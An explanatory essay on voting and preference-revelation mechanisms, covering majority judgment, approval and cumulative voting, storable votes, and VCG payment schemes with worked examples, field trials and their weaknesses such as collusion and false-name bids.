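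Another of his examples, which he credits to the mathematician Warren Smith, is based on the American presidential election of 2000.

| Share of voters | Gore | Nader | Bush |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 20 | 6 | 0 |
| 3% | 4 | 20 | 0 |
| 48% | 2 | 0 | 20 |
| Median | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Average | 10.9 | 3.5 | 9.6 |

Ralph Nader, the favourite of 3 per cent of voters, wins if the highest median grade decides the election, because Al Gore's supporters graded Nader slightly higher than Nader's supporters graded Gore. Gore would win if the highest average grade decided it.

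Laslier also has an example that looks more like ordinary politics than these hand-made cases. Voters are spread along a line from 0 on the left to 1 on the right, with 49 per cent spaced evenly across the left half and 51 per cent evenly across the right. The candidate who beats every rival in a two-way vote stands at 0.51, just right of the centre. But if voters grade candidates by how close they are, the candidate with the highest median grade stands at about 0.75. Because the right half is slightly more crowded, a candidate in the middle of it has 50 per cent of the electorate within a slightly shorter distance than a centrist does. The median doesn't depend on how far away the other voters are.

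Under majority judgment, people can also get a worse result by voting than by staying away. In another of Laslier's examples, nine friends choose between two restaurants, and A wins with a median grade of "quite good" against "acceptable" for B. Two latecomers then grade A "excellent" and B "very good". A's median doesn't change, but B's rises to "good", so B wins even though both latecomers prefer A.

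Balinski replied in *Réponse à des Critiques du Jugement Majoritaire* that Laslier had described the method and its "supposed paradoxes" very strangely. He and Laraki reject the idea that voting is about comparing candidates in pairs, so they have some reason not to worry when the majority's favourite loses. The restaurant case is harder to dismiss on those grounds, because the latecomers gave A the better grade in the common language itself and their ballots still counted against it. Laslier also doubts that anyone could check whether all voters mean the same thing by "acceptable".

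### How French voters graded

According to *Framed Field Experiments* (2010), French researchers began testing these ballots on real voters during the 2002 presidential election. Balinski, Laraki, Laslier and Karine Van der Straeten tried approval voting alongside the official first round in a village and in five polling places in Orsay, a town near Paris. Voters' opinions were more complicated than a single vote could express. The 2,587 participants cast 813 different ballots on the 16 candidates. If everyone had judged the candidates by their distance along a single left–right line, there could have been at most 137 different sincere ballots.

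In April 2007, Balinski and Laraki returned to three Orsay polling places to try majority judgment. After voting officially, people could fill in a second ballot, on which they judged "in conscience" what kind of president each of 12 candidates would be. The six grades ran from "excellent" to "to reject", and all but the last were familiar from French schools. A third of the participants did not single out one favourite, and the average participant rejected more than a third of the candidates.

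The centrist François Bayrou came third in the official vote at these polling places, with 25.5 per cent. But *Balinski & Laraki's Orsay Range Voting experiment*, a page on a website that campaigns for score voting, puts him first on the average and median of the 1,733 usable ballots. He also leads a simulated approval count, with 51.1 per cent against 44.8 for the socialist Ségolène Royal and 44.1 for Nicolas Sarkozy, who went on to win the presidency. National polls had Bayrou beating each of them in a runoff. In Orsay, then, the result depended heavily on whether voters could grade every candidate or name only one, and hardly at all on how the researchers counted the grades.

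Orsay was not typical of France. Bayrou did much better there than nationally, and Le Pen much worse. The second ballot did not affect the result, so people had no reason to exaggerate, and Balinski and Laraki accept that some would have done so in a binding election. In a poll on the day of the real vote, 31 per cent of Royal's voters and 25 per cent of Sarkozy's said they had chosen mainly for tactical reasons. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary people can grade a dozen candidates, but it did not test whether the median resists manipulation by voters.

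Other researchers ran trials in several French towns in 2007, using approval ballots and numerical grades, and voters often said they liked expressing finer opinions. In January 2022, about 390,000 people used majority judgment online in the Primaire populaire, an attempt by activists to unite the French left behind one presidential candidate. Christiane Taubira won with a median of "good". Her best-known rivals had said beforehand that they would ignore the result, and they stayed in the race. She dropped out in March because she could not collect the 500 signatures from elected officials that candidates need. Voters had more reason to exaggerate in this primary than in Orsay, but the published medians don't show how many did.

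### Fargo and St. Louis

Fargo, North Dakota, was the first American city to use approval voting, as Moen reports in *North Dakota moves closer to banning alternative voting methods*. Its voters adopted the system in 2018, after candidates had won city commission seats with small shares of the vote in crowded races. Gall (2025), in *Fargo’s odd voting system banned by North Dakota Legislature*, writes that the city used it in three elections and that winners' support rose from about 17 per cent in 2018 to about 45 per cent in 2024. Part of that rise is automatic, because a voter who can tick several names adds to several candidates' percentages, so the figures don't show that the later winners were more popular.

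North Dakota's legislature ended the experiment with *House Bill No. 1297* (2025), which prohibits approval voting and ranked-choice voting in elections for any local, state or federal office and voids conflicting city ordinances. It passed the House by 75 votes to 16 and the Senate by 38 to 8, and Governor Kelly Armstrong signed it on 16 April 2025. According to The Federalist's *North Dakota Becomes 15th State To Prohibit Ranked-Choice Voting In Elections* (2025), he said the state needed a "consistent, efficient and easy-to-understand voter experience". Reform Fargo, which had campaigned for approval voting, called the law a ban on local control of elections. The bill does not mention score voting or STAR voting, and no North Dakota city was using either. The main users of STAR voting so far are political parties in Oregon, including the state's Democrats, who have used it to elect presidential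 delegates.

St. Louis adopted approval voting by referendum in November 2020. Voters approve as many candidates as they like in a non-partisan primary, and the top two go on to an ordinary general election. Missouri added a one-vote rule to its constitution in 2024 but made an exception that let the city keep its system. St. Louis used it to elect a mayor in 2025.

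## Does a limited budget of votes make voters show what matters most?

With graded ballots, voters can exaggerate how much they care about one issue without giving up influence on another. A vote budget forces a trade-off, because a vote spent on the library cannot also be spent on the road. Ford (2018), in *A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice*, compares the votes to coins in a temporary currency that everyone receives in equal amounts. But voters may still have reasons to spend their votes on something other than what they care about most.

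### Electing several people at once

Cumulative voting has the longest record of any vote budget. Each voter usually has as many votes as there are seats, and may spread them across candidates or give them all to one, which is called *plumping*.

Suppose 1,000 voters elect a council of five, with five votes each. If 167 of them give all their votes to the same candidate, she gets 835. The other 833 voters have 4,165 votes, enough to give five candidates 833 each, so they cannot keep her out. With 166 supporters she would get 830 votes, and the majority could give each of its five candidates 834. In general, a group can guarantee itself m of k seats if it makes up more than m/(k + 1) of the voters.

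However, the group has to divide its votes well. If the 167 split their votes evenly between two candidates, both can lose. A majority can also spread its votes too thinly. Suppose 600 voters divide their 3,000 votes equally among five candidates, who get 600 each, while the other 400 voters divide their 2,000 votes among only three, who get about 667 each. The smaller group then wins three of the five seats. The larger group could have guaranteed itself three seats by backing only three candidates.

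Illinois elected the lower house of its legislature by cumulative voting from 1870 to 1980. Each district had three seats, so a party with just over a quarter of the voters could win one even where its rival dominated. Voters ended the system with a constitutional amendment that also cut the number of seats in the house by a third.

Many companies use cumulative voting to elect their boards, and seven American states require it. Opponents say that divided boards hurt long-term profits. A company can weaken the system by electing fewer directors at a time. On a board of nine, shareholders need just over 10 per cent of the votes to win a seat if all the directors are elected together, but just over 25 per cent if three are elected each year.

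From the late 1980s, American local governments also adopted cumulative voting to settle lawsuits over elections in which a majority that voted together could win every seat. By March 2012, more than fifty communities used it because of cases under the Voting Rights Act of 1965. They included Peoria, Illinois, which used it for half its city council, and Amarillo, Texas, which used it for its school board.

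Casella (2011), in *Agenda control as a cheap talk game*, cites theoretical, field and laboratory studies showing that cumulative voting increases minority representation. But a group that gives all its votes to one candidate wins its seat whether its members are passionate or only mildly interested, so better representation doesn't show how strongly voters care. Casella et al., in *Protecting Minorities in Large Binary Elections*, knew of no analysis of whether cumulative voting leads to efficient outcomes.

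### Saving votes for later

The economist Alessandra Casella designed a vote budget for committees that decide one yes-or-no proposal after another. In *Storable votes* (Casella 2005), each member gets one vote per meeting and can save it for a later meeting. Casella had the European Union in mind, and gave the example of the European Central Bank's council voting each month on whether to change interest rates. In a later version, each member has a regular vote on every proposal and some bonus votes to add to any proposals she chooses. The side with more votes wins each proposal.

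Suppose the five voters from the running example also have to decide on a new library.

| Voter | Original proposal | Library |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | +1 | +4 |
| Ben | +2 | +4 |
| Cy | +3 | +4 |
| Dee | −4 | −1 |
| Eli | −5 | −1 |
| Total value of acceptance | −3 | +10 |

When each voter has one vote on each proposal, both pass by 3 to 2, for a total value of 7. If each voter also gets one bonus vote and uses it on the proposal she cares about more, Dee and Eli defeat the original proposal by 4 to 3, while the library passes by 6 to 2. The total value rises to 10.

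The same ballots can also reduce total value. Suppose instead that Ana, Ben and Cy each gain 4 from the original proposal and 5 from the library, while Dee and Eli each lose 3 from the original proposal and 1 from the library. Everyone has the same first priority as before, so the original proposal again fails by 4 to 3. Accepting it would have added 6, so the total is 13 instead of 19. Dee and Eli won because they cared more about the proposal than about the library, even though the proposal mattered more to each of their opponents than to either of them.

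Whether storable votes help on average depends on how often each kind of case arises. Casella proved that they do for two voters whose values are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. A voter who casts more votes always gets her way. If they cast equal numbers, she gets her way three times in four, because they agree half the time and otherwise toss a coin. If she casts fewer, she gets her way only when they agree. So one more vote raises her chance of getting her way by 25 percentage points, whatever the other voter does, and a vote saved for the last meeting raises it by the same amount there. She should therefore cast the vote now if the issue matters more to her than average, and otherwise save it.

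The gain can disappear in slightly larger groups. With two meetings, three or five voters, and every strength of preference equally likely, storable votes do worse than ordinary ones. One reason is that members cast all their remaining votes at the last meeting, however little they care. Someone with two votes left can tie with two opponents and win the coin toss on an issue she barely cares about. Ordinary majority rule also does better with an odd number of voters because votes never tie. Casella's calculations suggest that to do better than ordinary votes, storable votes need a larger group, a longer series of decisions, or preferences that are usually mild and only occasionally strong.

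### Testing storable votes in the laboratory

In *An experimental study of storable votes* (2006), Casella, Gelman and Palfrey tested whether people could use the system. They ran 13 sessions with 182 students at the California Institute of Technology and the University of California, Los Angeles. Students voted in groups of two, three or six on a series of two or three proposals. For each proposal, a computer gave every student a random value between −100 and +100, and the researchers paid them according to the values of the proposals decided in their favor. Students had one regular vote per proposal and as many bonus votes as there were proposals. Nearly every session repeated the series 30 times, with new groups each time.

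The researchers scored the results on a scale where 0 means tossing a coin whenever the group disagrees and 100 means always choosing the efficient outcome. The table shows their predicted equilibrium scores and the average difference storable votes made in the experiment.

| Group size | Ordinary votes, predicted | Storable votes, two proposals, predicted | Storable votes, three proposals, predicted | Measured difference from ordinary votes |
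|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 37 | 52.6 | +38 |
| 3 | 85.7 | 80.4 to 85.7 | 80.7 | −3 |
| 6 | 80.8 | 86.5 | 86.1 | +4 |

On average, students captured 93 per cent of the available gain over ordinary votes. Most of the advantage came in groups of two, where a disagreement under majority rule has to be settled by a coin toss. No group actually cast ordinary votes, so the comparison used a calculation of what such votes would have produced with the same values.

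Students did well without finding the best strategy because they cast more votes when they cared more. With two voters and two proposals, a student should use both her bonus votes on the first proposal if it is worth more than 50 to her, and save both otherwise. Most students instead cast one vote when they cared little, two when they cared moderately and three when they cared a lot. This mistake may even have helped them. If both voters followed such a rule, with cut-offs at 33 and 66, they would score 44 instead of 37, although each could then gain by departing from it.

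The computer drew each student's values independently, so nobody belonged to a permanent minority. Casella, Palfrey and Riezman (2005), in *Minorities and Storable Votes*, studied groups with a fixed minority and found that the minority could gain power without reducing total value. In the laboratory, the minority won some decisions, but fewer than it would have if the group had always chosen the efficient outcome.

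Casella and Gelman (2008) proposed storable votes for referenda, where voters often decide several questions on the same day. To see how this might work, Casella et al. attached a survey to the ballots in student elections at two Columbia schools in 2006. Students said how important each contest was to them and where they would have used a bonus vote. When the minority cared especially strongly, bonus votes would have given it a 15 to 30 per cent chance of winning at least one contest. If it won one, there was an 85 to 95 per cent chance that total value would have risen. But the bonus votes were hypothetical, so students had no reason to use them strategically.

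### Rationing what people can claim

After seeing Casella's work, Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein showed in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (2007) that a budget can make people almost completely honest if a group makes many similar decisions. Their mechanism rations what people may say about their preferences.

In one of Jackson and Sonnenschein's examples, two people choose between a and b. The value each person places on b relative to a is equally likely to be −2, −1, 1 or 2, with negative values meaning that the person prefers a. They would like to follow whoever cares more and toss a coin if they disagree equally strongly. With a single decision, both would always claim to care strongly. So Jackson and Sonnenschein combine, say, 100 such decisions and require each person to report each of the four values exactly 25 times. The group then makes every decision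 as if the reports were true.

This encourages honesty because someone who swaps a high report with a low one wins more often where she cares less. Suppose she values b at 2 in one decision and at 1 in another. If the other person is honest, reporting 2 gives her a 7/8 chance of getting b, and reporting 1 gives her a 5/8 chance. Honest reports are worth 2 × 7/8 + 1 × 5/8 = 2.375 to her, while swapped reports are worth 2 × 5/8 + 1 × 7/8 = 2.125. Under majority voting with coin tosses, she would get b three times in four and expect 2.25.

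The quota still forces some lies. A person who values b at 2 in 27 of the 100 decisions has to misreport two of them. But as the number of decisions grows, her actual frequencies get closer to the expected ones, and the share of forced lies shrinks towards zero. Jackson and Sonnenschein proved that the results then approach what the group would have chosen if it had known everyone's preferences. This holds for any target rule, provided no other rule would benefit some people on average and harm no one. A person who is as honest as the quota allows does nearly as well as she would under the target rule, whatever the others do, and coalitions have almost nothing to gain. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) "Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions"*, corrected a definition in the original paper, but the theorem still holds.

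The designer needs to know how often each person will hold each preference. If the quota is based on a person feeling strongly about half the decisions, but she feels strongly about 90 per cent, she has to misreport her preferences on 40 per cent of the decisions. The decisions also have to be comparable and independent, so that the designer can't predict someone's view on one from her view on another. A company assigning routine tasks every week might come close to meeting these conditions, but a parliament deciding on a war, a budget and a parking law does not. With storable votes, the designer does not have to know the distribution of values to set up the system.

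### One price for every vote

Rafael Hortala-Vallve independently developed a system much like storable votes, except that people vote on all the issues at once and already know their views on each. In *Qualitative Voting* (Hortala-Vallve 2004), each voter spreads a fixed number of votes over several proposals. In a divorce settlement, for example, if one spouse cares mainly about the house and the other mainly about the car, each could win the one they care about by putting more votes on it, without negotiating a trade.

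Hortala-Vallve proved that his system is better for both voters than majority rule when there are two voters, two issues, and every strength of preference is equally likely. No other system that takes voters' incentives into account does better. The result extends to three voters if they care about the two issues to sufficiently different degrees. But the more predictable people's preferences are, the more strategically they vote, and there may be no equilibrium in which each voter sticks to a definite plan. Hortala-Vallve compares this to the Colonel Blotto game, in which two colonels divide their troops among several regions and the larger force in each region wins it, so a colonel who knows where the enemy's troops are will send his own elsewhere.

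He also proved two limits on strategy-proof systems without payments. Such a system can respond only to how much a voter cares about one issue relative to another. Multiplying all of Eli's values by ten would not change which ballot is best for him. If the system must also pass every proposal that everyone supports and reject every proposal that everyone opposes, it cannot respond even to relative intensity.

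Vote budgets like these have a *linear price*, meaning that the tenth vote on an issue uses as much of the budget as the first. In a large electorate, this encourages people to put all their votes on one issue. Suppose a voter values rent control at 10 and a library at 4, but thinks one more vote has a 1 in 1,000 chance of deciding the first and a 1 in 100 chance of deciding the second. Multiplying each value by its chance, a vote is worth 0.01 to her on rent control and 0.04 on the library. Her own votes barely change these chances, so if she has ten, she should put them all on the library. She should do the same even if she values rent control at 39.

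In a small committee, each extra vote can noticeably change the chance that the next one will matter, so Casella and colleagues predicted that voters in groups of six would sometimes split their bonus votes. Voters in small groups also have to guess what the others will do. In the library example, Dee and Eli won earlier only because their opponents did not anticipate their votes. If Ana and Ben expect Dee and Eli to put their bonus votes on the original proposal, they can safely move their own there, because the library will still pass by 4 to 2. The original proposal then passes by 5 to 4, and total value falls back to 7.

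Voters who cannot predict one another have less reason to do this. If everyone's values are independent and all the proposals look equally contested, a voter who expects the others to use their bonus votes on their top priorities does best to do the same. Casella gives the example of a committee of three with two proposals, where the other two members know that the chair will use her bonus vote on the first. They should then use theirs on it only if they care about it at least one and a half times as much as the second. Each therefore uses the bonus vote on the same proposal as the chair a third of the time instead of half.

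### Who decides what is on the agenda?

A chair might exploit this by choosing the order of business. She could put her favourite proposal last, hoping the others would use up their bonus votes before reaching it, or always put it in the same place to signal that they shouldn't contest it. Casella found that controlling the order helped the chair only slightly in theory, and tested this in the laboratory with groups of three and four students. Chairs didn't settle on a predictable order, and the other students mostly didn't treat the order as a signal. Nearly 70 per cent of students used their bonus vote on their top priority more than nine times in ten. In groups of four, chairs earned only 0.4 to 0.6 per cent more than other members.

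Choosing what the group votes on could be a greater power. In the library example, suppose a chair wants the original proposal to pass. She adds a third proposal that would make Dee and Eli worse off by 6 each and the others better off by 0.5 each. Dee and Eli move their bonus votes to the third proposal and defeat it by 4 to 3, but the original proposal then passes by 3 to 2. It would still pass, by 6 to 4, if everyone had a second bonus vote and all five used their bonus votes on their top two priorities.

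Casella left the study of control over the agenda's content for later work, but tentatively expected such control to matter mainly as another way for the chair to signal her priorities. In this example, the chair only needs to know what Dee and Eli fear most and doesn't need to signal anything. They cannot safely ignore her decoy, because it would pass by 3 to 2 without their bonus votes.

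## Can payments make honest reporting the best strategy?

A vote budget works by making people choose between issues, so it can't help a group that has only one question to decide. Such a group could ask people to offer money for the result they prefer. But if everyone paid what they offered, each voter would offer less than the result is worth to her and hope that others covered the difference. The VCG mechanism avoids this by charging a voter only if her report changes the outcome, and by basing the charge on other people's reports.

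Suppose the five voters report their values in dollars: +1, +2, +3, −4 and −5. The group rejects the proposal, and Dee and Eli are the pivotal voters. Without Dee's report, the proposal would have passed and the other four would have gained a total of $1, so she pays $1. Eli's report costs the other four $2, so he pays $2. Ana, Ben and Cy pay nothing.

Ana can still make the proposal pass by writing +5, but the others' reports sum to −4, so she would pay 4 for a proposal worth 1 to her. Dee can't reduce her payment by writing −3.5 instead of −4, because she would still be pivotal and still pay 1. To avoid paying, she would have to understate her loss so much that the proposal passed, and she would then lose 4.

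### Why honesty is always a best choice

Let d be a possible decision, vᵢ(d) its true value to voter i, rᵢ(d) the value she reports, and Rᵢ(d) the total that everyone else reports. The group takes the decision d* that maximises rᵢ(d) + Rᵢ(d). In a *Groves scheme*, voter i then receives

tᵢ = Rᵢ(d*) + hᵢ

where hᵢ may depend on the other voters' reports but not on hers. If tᵢ is negative, she pays that amount.

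The voter ends up with vᵢ(d*) + Rᵢ(d*) + hᵢ. Since she can't affect hᵢ, she wants the group to take the decision that maximises vᵢ(d) + Rᵢ(d). If she reports honestly, rᵢ equals vᵢ, and the group takes that decision. No other report can leave her better off, even if everybody else is lying. Holmström (1979), in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains*, gives a version of this proof and credits the idea to Theodore Groves and Martin Loeb.

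The simplest Groves scheme sets hᵢ to zero, but it is very expensive. If five neighbours would each gain 1 from a free project, each receives the other four's total of 4, so the organisers pay out 20 for a project worth 5. Edward Clarke's *pivot rule* avoids this expense by setting hᵢ = −Rᵢ(eᵢ), where eᵢ is the decision that would be best for everyone else. Voter i then pays Rᵢ(eᵢ) − Rᵢ(d*), which is the loss her report causes the others. Eli pays 2, because the others would have gained 2 from acceptance and get 0 from rejection.

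The same formula works with more than two options. In an example from *A New and Superior Process for Making Social Choices* (Tideman and Tullock, 1976), three voters value three options as follows.

| Voter | A | B | C | Best option for the other two | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | $20 | $0 | C, by $70 to $40 for A | $30 |
| 2 | $0 | $60 | $20 | A | $0 |
| 3 | $40 | $0 | $50 | B, by $80 to $50 for A | $30 |
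| Total | $90 | $80 | $70 | | $60 |

Majority votes between pairs of options would form a cycle here, since A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If the dollar values are added up instead, A wins.

The proof adds a voter's payment to the value she places on the decision, which assumes that a dollar is worth the same to her however many she has left. Economists call such preferences *quasi-linear*. Tideman and Tullock give an example in which this assumption fails. A voter might pay $22 to get B instead of C and $32 to get A instead of B, but only $50 to get A instead of C, because paying the first $22 would leave her poorer. Suppose a second voter has the opposite preferences and would pay $21, $31 and $51 for the reverse changes. Comparing their offers pair by pair again produces a circle: A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Tideman and Tullock therefore have each voter place all the options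 on a single dollar scale, even if that only approximates her preferences. The approximation is reasonable for small sums, but not for decisions that could make someone lose her home.

### From auctions to public decisions

In 1954, Paul Samuelson argued that no scheme could get people to reveal what a public good was worth to them, because "any one person can hope to snatch some selfish benefit" by misreporting. Tideman and Plassmann write in *Efficient Collective Decision-Making, Marginal Cost Pricing, and Quadratic Voting* (2016) that this discouraged many economists from looking for such a scheme. The solution came from work on markets for private goods.

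In 1961, William Vickrey described how a government agency could learn buyers' and sellers' true valuations by paying or charging each of them according to their effect on everyone else. He realised that this scheme would run a deficit, saw no way to fix it, and turned to auctions. In his second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. This is the VCG payment for a single item, because the winner's presence deprives the runner-up of an item worth that much to her.

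Clarke applied a similar idea to public goods in 1971, apparently without knowing Vickrey's work. He was a doctoral student, and Gordon Tullock accepted his paper for *Public Choice* without understanding it. Tullock thought the paper was important if it was right, according to *Tullock, Tideman, and the Origins of the Demand-Revealing Process* (Tideman 2013). Meanwhile, Groves had reached the same principle by asking how to motivate members of a team. He published a rigorous version in 1973, and he and Loeb proposed Clarke's mechanism in 1975 without having heard of Clarke.

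Tideman and Tullock then proposed using the scheme for public decisions in general. They said it was immune to strategic manoeuvring by individuals, but conceded that coalitions could still manipulate the result. They also said it avoided Arrow's impossibility theorem by using more information than rankings provide.

### Is there any other way to do it?

Laffont and Green (1977), in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, proved that when voters may have almost any values, Groves schemes are the only mechanisms that are always efficient and strategy-proof.

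In Eli's case, the others' reports sum to +2, so rejecting the proposal is efficient only if he would lose more than 2 from it. If blocking it cost him 1.50 and his true loss were 1.80, he would exaggerate his loss to block it, although acceptance would be efficient. If blocking it cost him 2.50 and his true loss were 2.30, he would understate his loss and let it pass, although rejection would be efficient. Only a price of exactly 2 gives the right result for every possible loss. His payment can depend on his report only through the decision it leads to, because otherwise he would choose the cheapest report that led to the same decision.

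This argument works only if Eli's loss can take any value near 2. If losses had to be whole numbers, a price of 2.50 would work just as well. Holmström showed that Groves schemes are still the only option on much smaller sets of possible values, as long as one can move smoothly from any allowed valuation to any other. He called this a negative result because it means restricting voters' preferences will rarely remove the schemes' drawbacks.

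The main drawback is that the payments don't generally sum to zero. Leonid Hurwicz, Green and Laffont, and Mark Walker proved in various settings that a mechanism can't always be strategy-proof and efficient and also have payments that sum to zero. In *On the Nonexistence of a Dominant Strategy Mechanism*, Walker (1980) found that in a broad class of problems, any strategy-proof mechanism gives non-optimal results "virtually everywhere" if money that leaves the group counts as a loss.

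In the five-voter example, that loss cancels the whole benefit of the better decision. Majority rule accepts the proposal, which leaves the group worse off by a total of 3. The VCG mechanism rejects it, but Dee and Eli pay 3 between them, so the group is still worse off by 3 if that money leaves it.

### What to do with the money

Sharing the money equally, the obvious remedy, gives people a reason to lie. With honest reports, each of the five gets back 0.60. Suppose Cy reports +5 instead of +3. The sum rises to −1, so the proposal still fails and he still pays nothing. But Dee's payment rises from 1 to 3, and Eli's from 2 to 4, because the others' reports now add up to more in favour of the proposal. Cy's share of the revenue rises to 1.40.

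To keep Cy honest, the group must give him a refund that does not depend on his own report. In 1997, Martin Bailey suggested giving each voter a fraction of what the group would have collected if she had been absent. With N voters, the fraction is (N − 2)/(N − 1)², or 3/16 for five voters. Without Dee, the proposal would have passed, with Ben paying 1 and Cy paying 2, so Dee gets 3/16 of 3, or about 0.56. Ana and Eli each get about 0.19, and Ben and Cy get nothing. In total, the group gets back about 0.94 of the 3 it paid.

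Bailey's refunds can also exceed the revenue. If Dee had reported +3, the proposal would have passed with enough support that no single voter was pivotal, so nobody would have paid anything. Dee would still have been due her refund of 0.56.

Drexl and Kleiner's *Why Voting?* uses this type of case to show that a group making a yes-or-no decision can't safely refund anything. It considers strategy-proof mechanisms that treat voters anonymously, never run a deficit, and give nobody a reason to stay away. A voter's refund can't be negative, because someone who didn't care about the result would then stay away. It can't be positive either, because whatever the others report, she could have copied the largest report on the winning side. Nobody would then have been pivotal, and the group would have had no revenue to pay for her refund.

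Drexl and Kleiner then ask which of these mechanisms is best for the voters if wasted money counts as a loss. For distributions of values that they call regular, the best mechanism is a vote without payments, in which the proposal passes if it gets at least a fixed number of yes votes. This is a serious argument against using VCG mechanisms in committees, even though majority rule ignores strength of preference.

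Refunds work much better when a group is allocating an item. In 2006, Ruggiero Cavallo suggested that each of n people receive 1/n of the smallest revenue that any report from that person could have produced, given everyone else's reports. Suppose ten people bid for one item, and the top three bids are $100, $90 and $80. The winner pays $90. The two highest bidders get back $8 each and the other eight get $9 each, so only $2 is left over. For auctions of several identical items, Mingyu Guo and Vincent Conitzer later designed refunds that return the largest possible share of the revenue in the worst case. In a yes-or-no vote, Cavallo's rule returns nothing, because each voter could always have made a report that left no revenue.

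Tideman and Tullock didn't think the surplus mattered much. They suggested wasting it, giving it to non-voters, or having two communities swap their surpluses, so that nobody's report would affect her own refund. They also thought that with more than about 100 voters, an equal refund would hardly distort incentives, because in most cases nobody would be pivotal and there would be no revenue to share. They estimated that if Americans used the process to set the annual federal budget, the payments would total about $2,000, or a thousandth of a penny per person.

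But voters in a large group also have less incentive to take part. Tideman and Tullock admit that a voter with almost no chance of being pivotal has little reason to vote, let alone to study the question and work out how much the outcome is worth to her.

### Balancing the budget with averages

In 1979, Kenneth Arrow and, separately, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet found that a group can balance its budget if it accepts a weaker guarantee of honesty. Under their *expected-externality mechanism*, each person pays the loss her report would cause the others on average, instead of the loss it actually causes. Her payment then depends only on her own report, so the organisers can give it to the other voters without giving them a reason to lie.

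Suppose Fay and Gus are deciding whether to buy a piano for the flat they share. Fay would gain 3 or 6, and Gus would lose 4 or 8, with all four values equally likely. Buying it is efficient only if Fay would gain 6 and Gus would lose 4. If Fay reports 6, they buy it half the time, and Gus loses 4 when they do, so she pays him his average loss of 2. If she reports 3, they never buy it and she pays nothing. If Gus reports a loss of 8, they never buy it and Fay misses out on an average gain of 3, so he pays her 3.

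Each person's best choice is now to report honestly if the other does. If Fay would gain only 3 but reports 6, she gets the piano half the time, which is worth 1.50 to her, and pays 2. Gus has no reason to lie either, and every payment stays in the flat.

But suppose Fay suspects that Gus doesn't mind pianos much, and thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that he would lose only 4. Reporting 6 is then worth 2.70 to her and still costs 2, so she lies. Honesty is always her best choice under the VCG mechanism, whatever the others do, but here it is only an equilibrium, and only if everyone shares the beliefs that the organisers used to set the payments. Tideman and Plassmann consider that requirement this mechanism's main shortcoming. Flatmates might know each other well enough, but it is hard to see how a government could know the distribution of its citizens' values before asking them.

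### Two people can win for free

The proof that honesty is the best strategy covers only one person lying at a time, and two people can gain by lying together. If Ana and Ben each report +100, the sum is +194 and the proposal passes. Removing either report would still leave +94, so neither person is pivotal. They get what they want and pay nothing, while Dee and Eli together lose 9.

Ana and Ben don't need to trust each other. Other cartels often collapse because members gain by cheating, but Ana would gain nothing by going back to reporting +1. The proposal would still pass, and Ben would owe 5. Weyl (2013) points out in *Quadratic Vote Buying*, an early proposal for quadratic voting, that any two people have an equilibrium of this kind.

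Collusion can still be very expensive if the other side also colludes. Suppose Dee and Eli report −100 each. The proposal passes by 3, but Ana and Ben are now both pivotal and owe 97 each.

Green and Laffont (1979), in *On Coalition Incentive Compatibility*, proved that no Groves scheme is safe from collusion, even if organisers only need to guard against coalitions of one particular size. If organisers know who is colluding, they can treat each coalition as a single voter. Otherwise, Green and Laffont rely on the risk of colluding to deter it. In their model of a large electorate, nobody knows the other voters' total, which is as likely to be positive as negative. They calculate that a coalition does best when each member reports the sum of all the members' values, so two people who each value a proposal at 1 would each report 2. With so many voters, this gains them almost nothing.

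However, their calculation gives the point where a slightly larger lie stops helping the colluders, and a much larger lie can help them more. With 10,000 voters in their model, the others' total has a standard deviation of about 100. If the two colluders each report 1,000, they owe money only when that total is below −1,000, which practically never happens. They win almost every time instead of about half the time, without paying. The risk of having to pay deters them only if another group might report equally extreme numbers.

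One person with two accounts can do what Ana and Ben did. If Ana registers twice and reports +100 each time, either report is enough to win without the other, so she pays nothing. Weyl calls the harm one person can do this way under VCG "unlimited". Checking identities would stop her, but not two real people who agree to do the same.

Makoto Yokoo, Yuko Sakurai and Shigeo Matsubara studied such *false-name bids* in internet auctions for combinations of items. Suppose one bidder offers $10 for a pair of licences, and another values the pair at only $6. If both bid honestly, the first wins the pair. But if the second opens two accounts and bids $10 for a single licence from each, the accounts win both licences. Each account pays nothing, because the winning bids from everyone else total $10 with or without its bid. Yokoo and his colleagues proved that no efficient auction of this kind can always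 remove the incentive to use false names.

The auction designers Lawrence Ausubel and Paul Milgrom listed collusion by losing bidders and bidding under false names among the Vickrey auction's practical weaknesses. They also showed that a seller can earn little or nothing even when bidders value the items highly. In *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting*, Weyl (2015) cites them for the widely held view that collusion and fraud are VCG's greatest limitation in collective decisions. He adds that two colluders are also enough to defeat the expected-externality mechanism.

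### In the laboratory and in practice

Even people acting alone often fail to report honestly. In laboratory tests, researchers assign each participant a value so they can check whether reports are honest. Greg Attiyeh, Robert Franciosi and Mark Isaac tested the pivot rule this way in 2000 and found that few participants reported their true values. Toshiji Kawagoe and Takehiko Mori found in 2001 that more participants reported honestly when given tables of the payoffs from different reports, though many still misreported.

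Honesty is hard to learn under this mechanism because most lies change neither the decision nor the liar's payment. In the five-voter example, Cy can report anything below +6 without changing either, and Eli pays 2 whether he reports −3 or −3,000. A participant who exaggerates without any bad result may reasonably conclude that exaggerating is harmless. These lies matter when many people tell them at once, because the group then adds up the wrong numbers.

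Tideman (1983), in *An experiment in the demand-revealing process*, had groups of 10 to 60 people use the mechanism. Using it took some time but wasn't otherwise difficult. Many participants liked being able to show how much they cared, but others strongly resisted giving up one person, one vote. The outcome differed from majority rule in about a tenth of the decisions, and those changes improved efficiency by a modest 2.25 per cent.

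In 2007, the auction researcher Michael Rothkopf listed thirteen reasons why VCG mechanisms aren't practical. One is that the organiser can cheat. An organiser who keeps the payments could increase them by inventing a sixth voter who reports +2. The five-voter proposal would still fail, but Dee and Eli would owe a total of 7 instead of 3, and they couldn't detect the cheating without seeing the other ballots. Another reason is that honest reports reveal valuable information. If Eli tells the group that the proposal would lose him $5, anyone who negotiates with him later knows he would pay up to $5 to avoid it.

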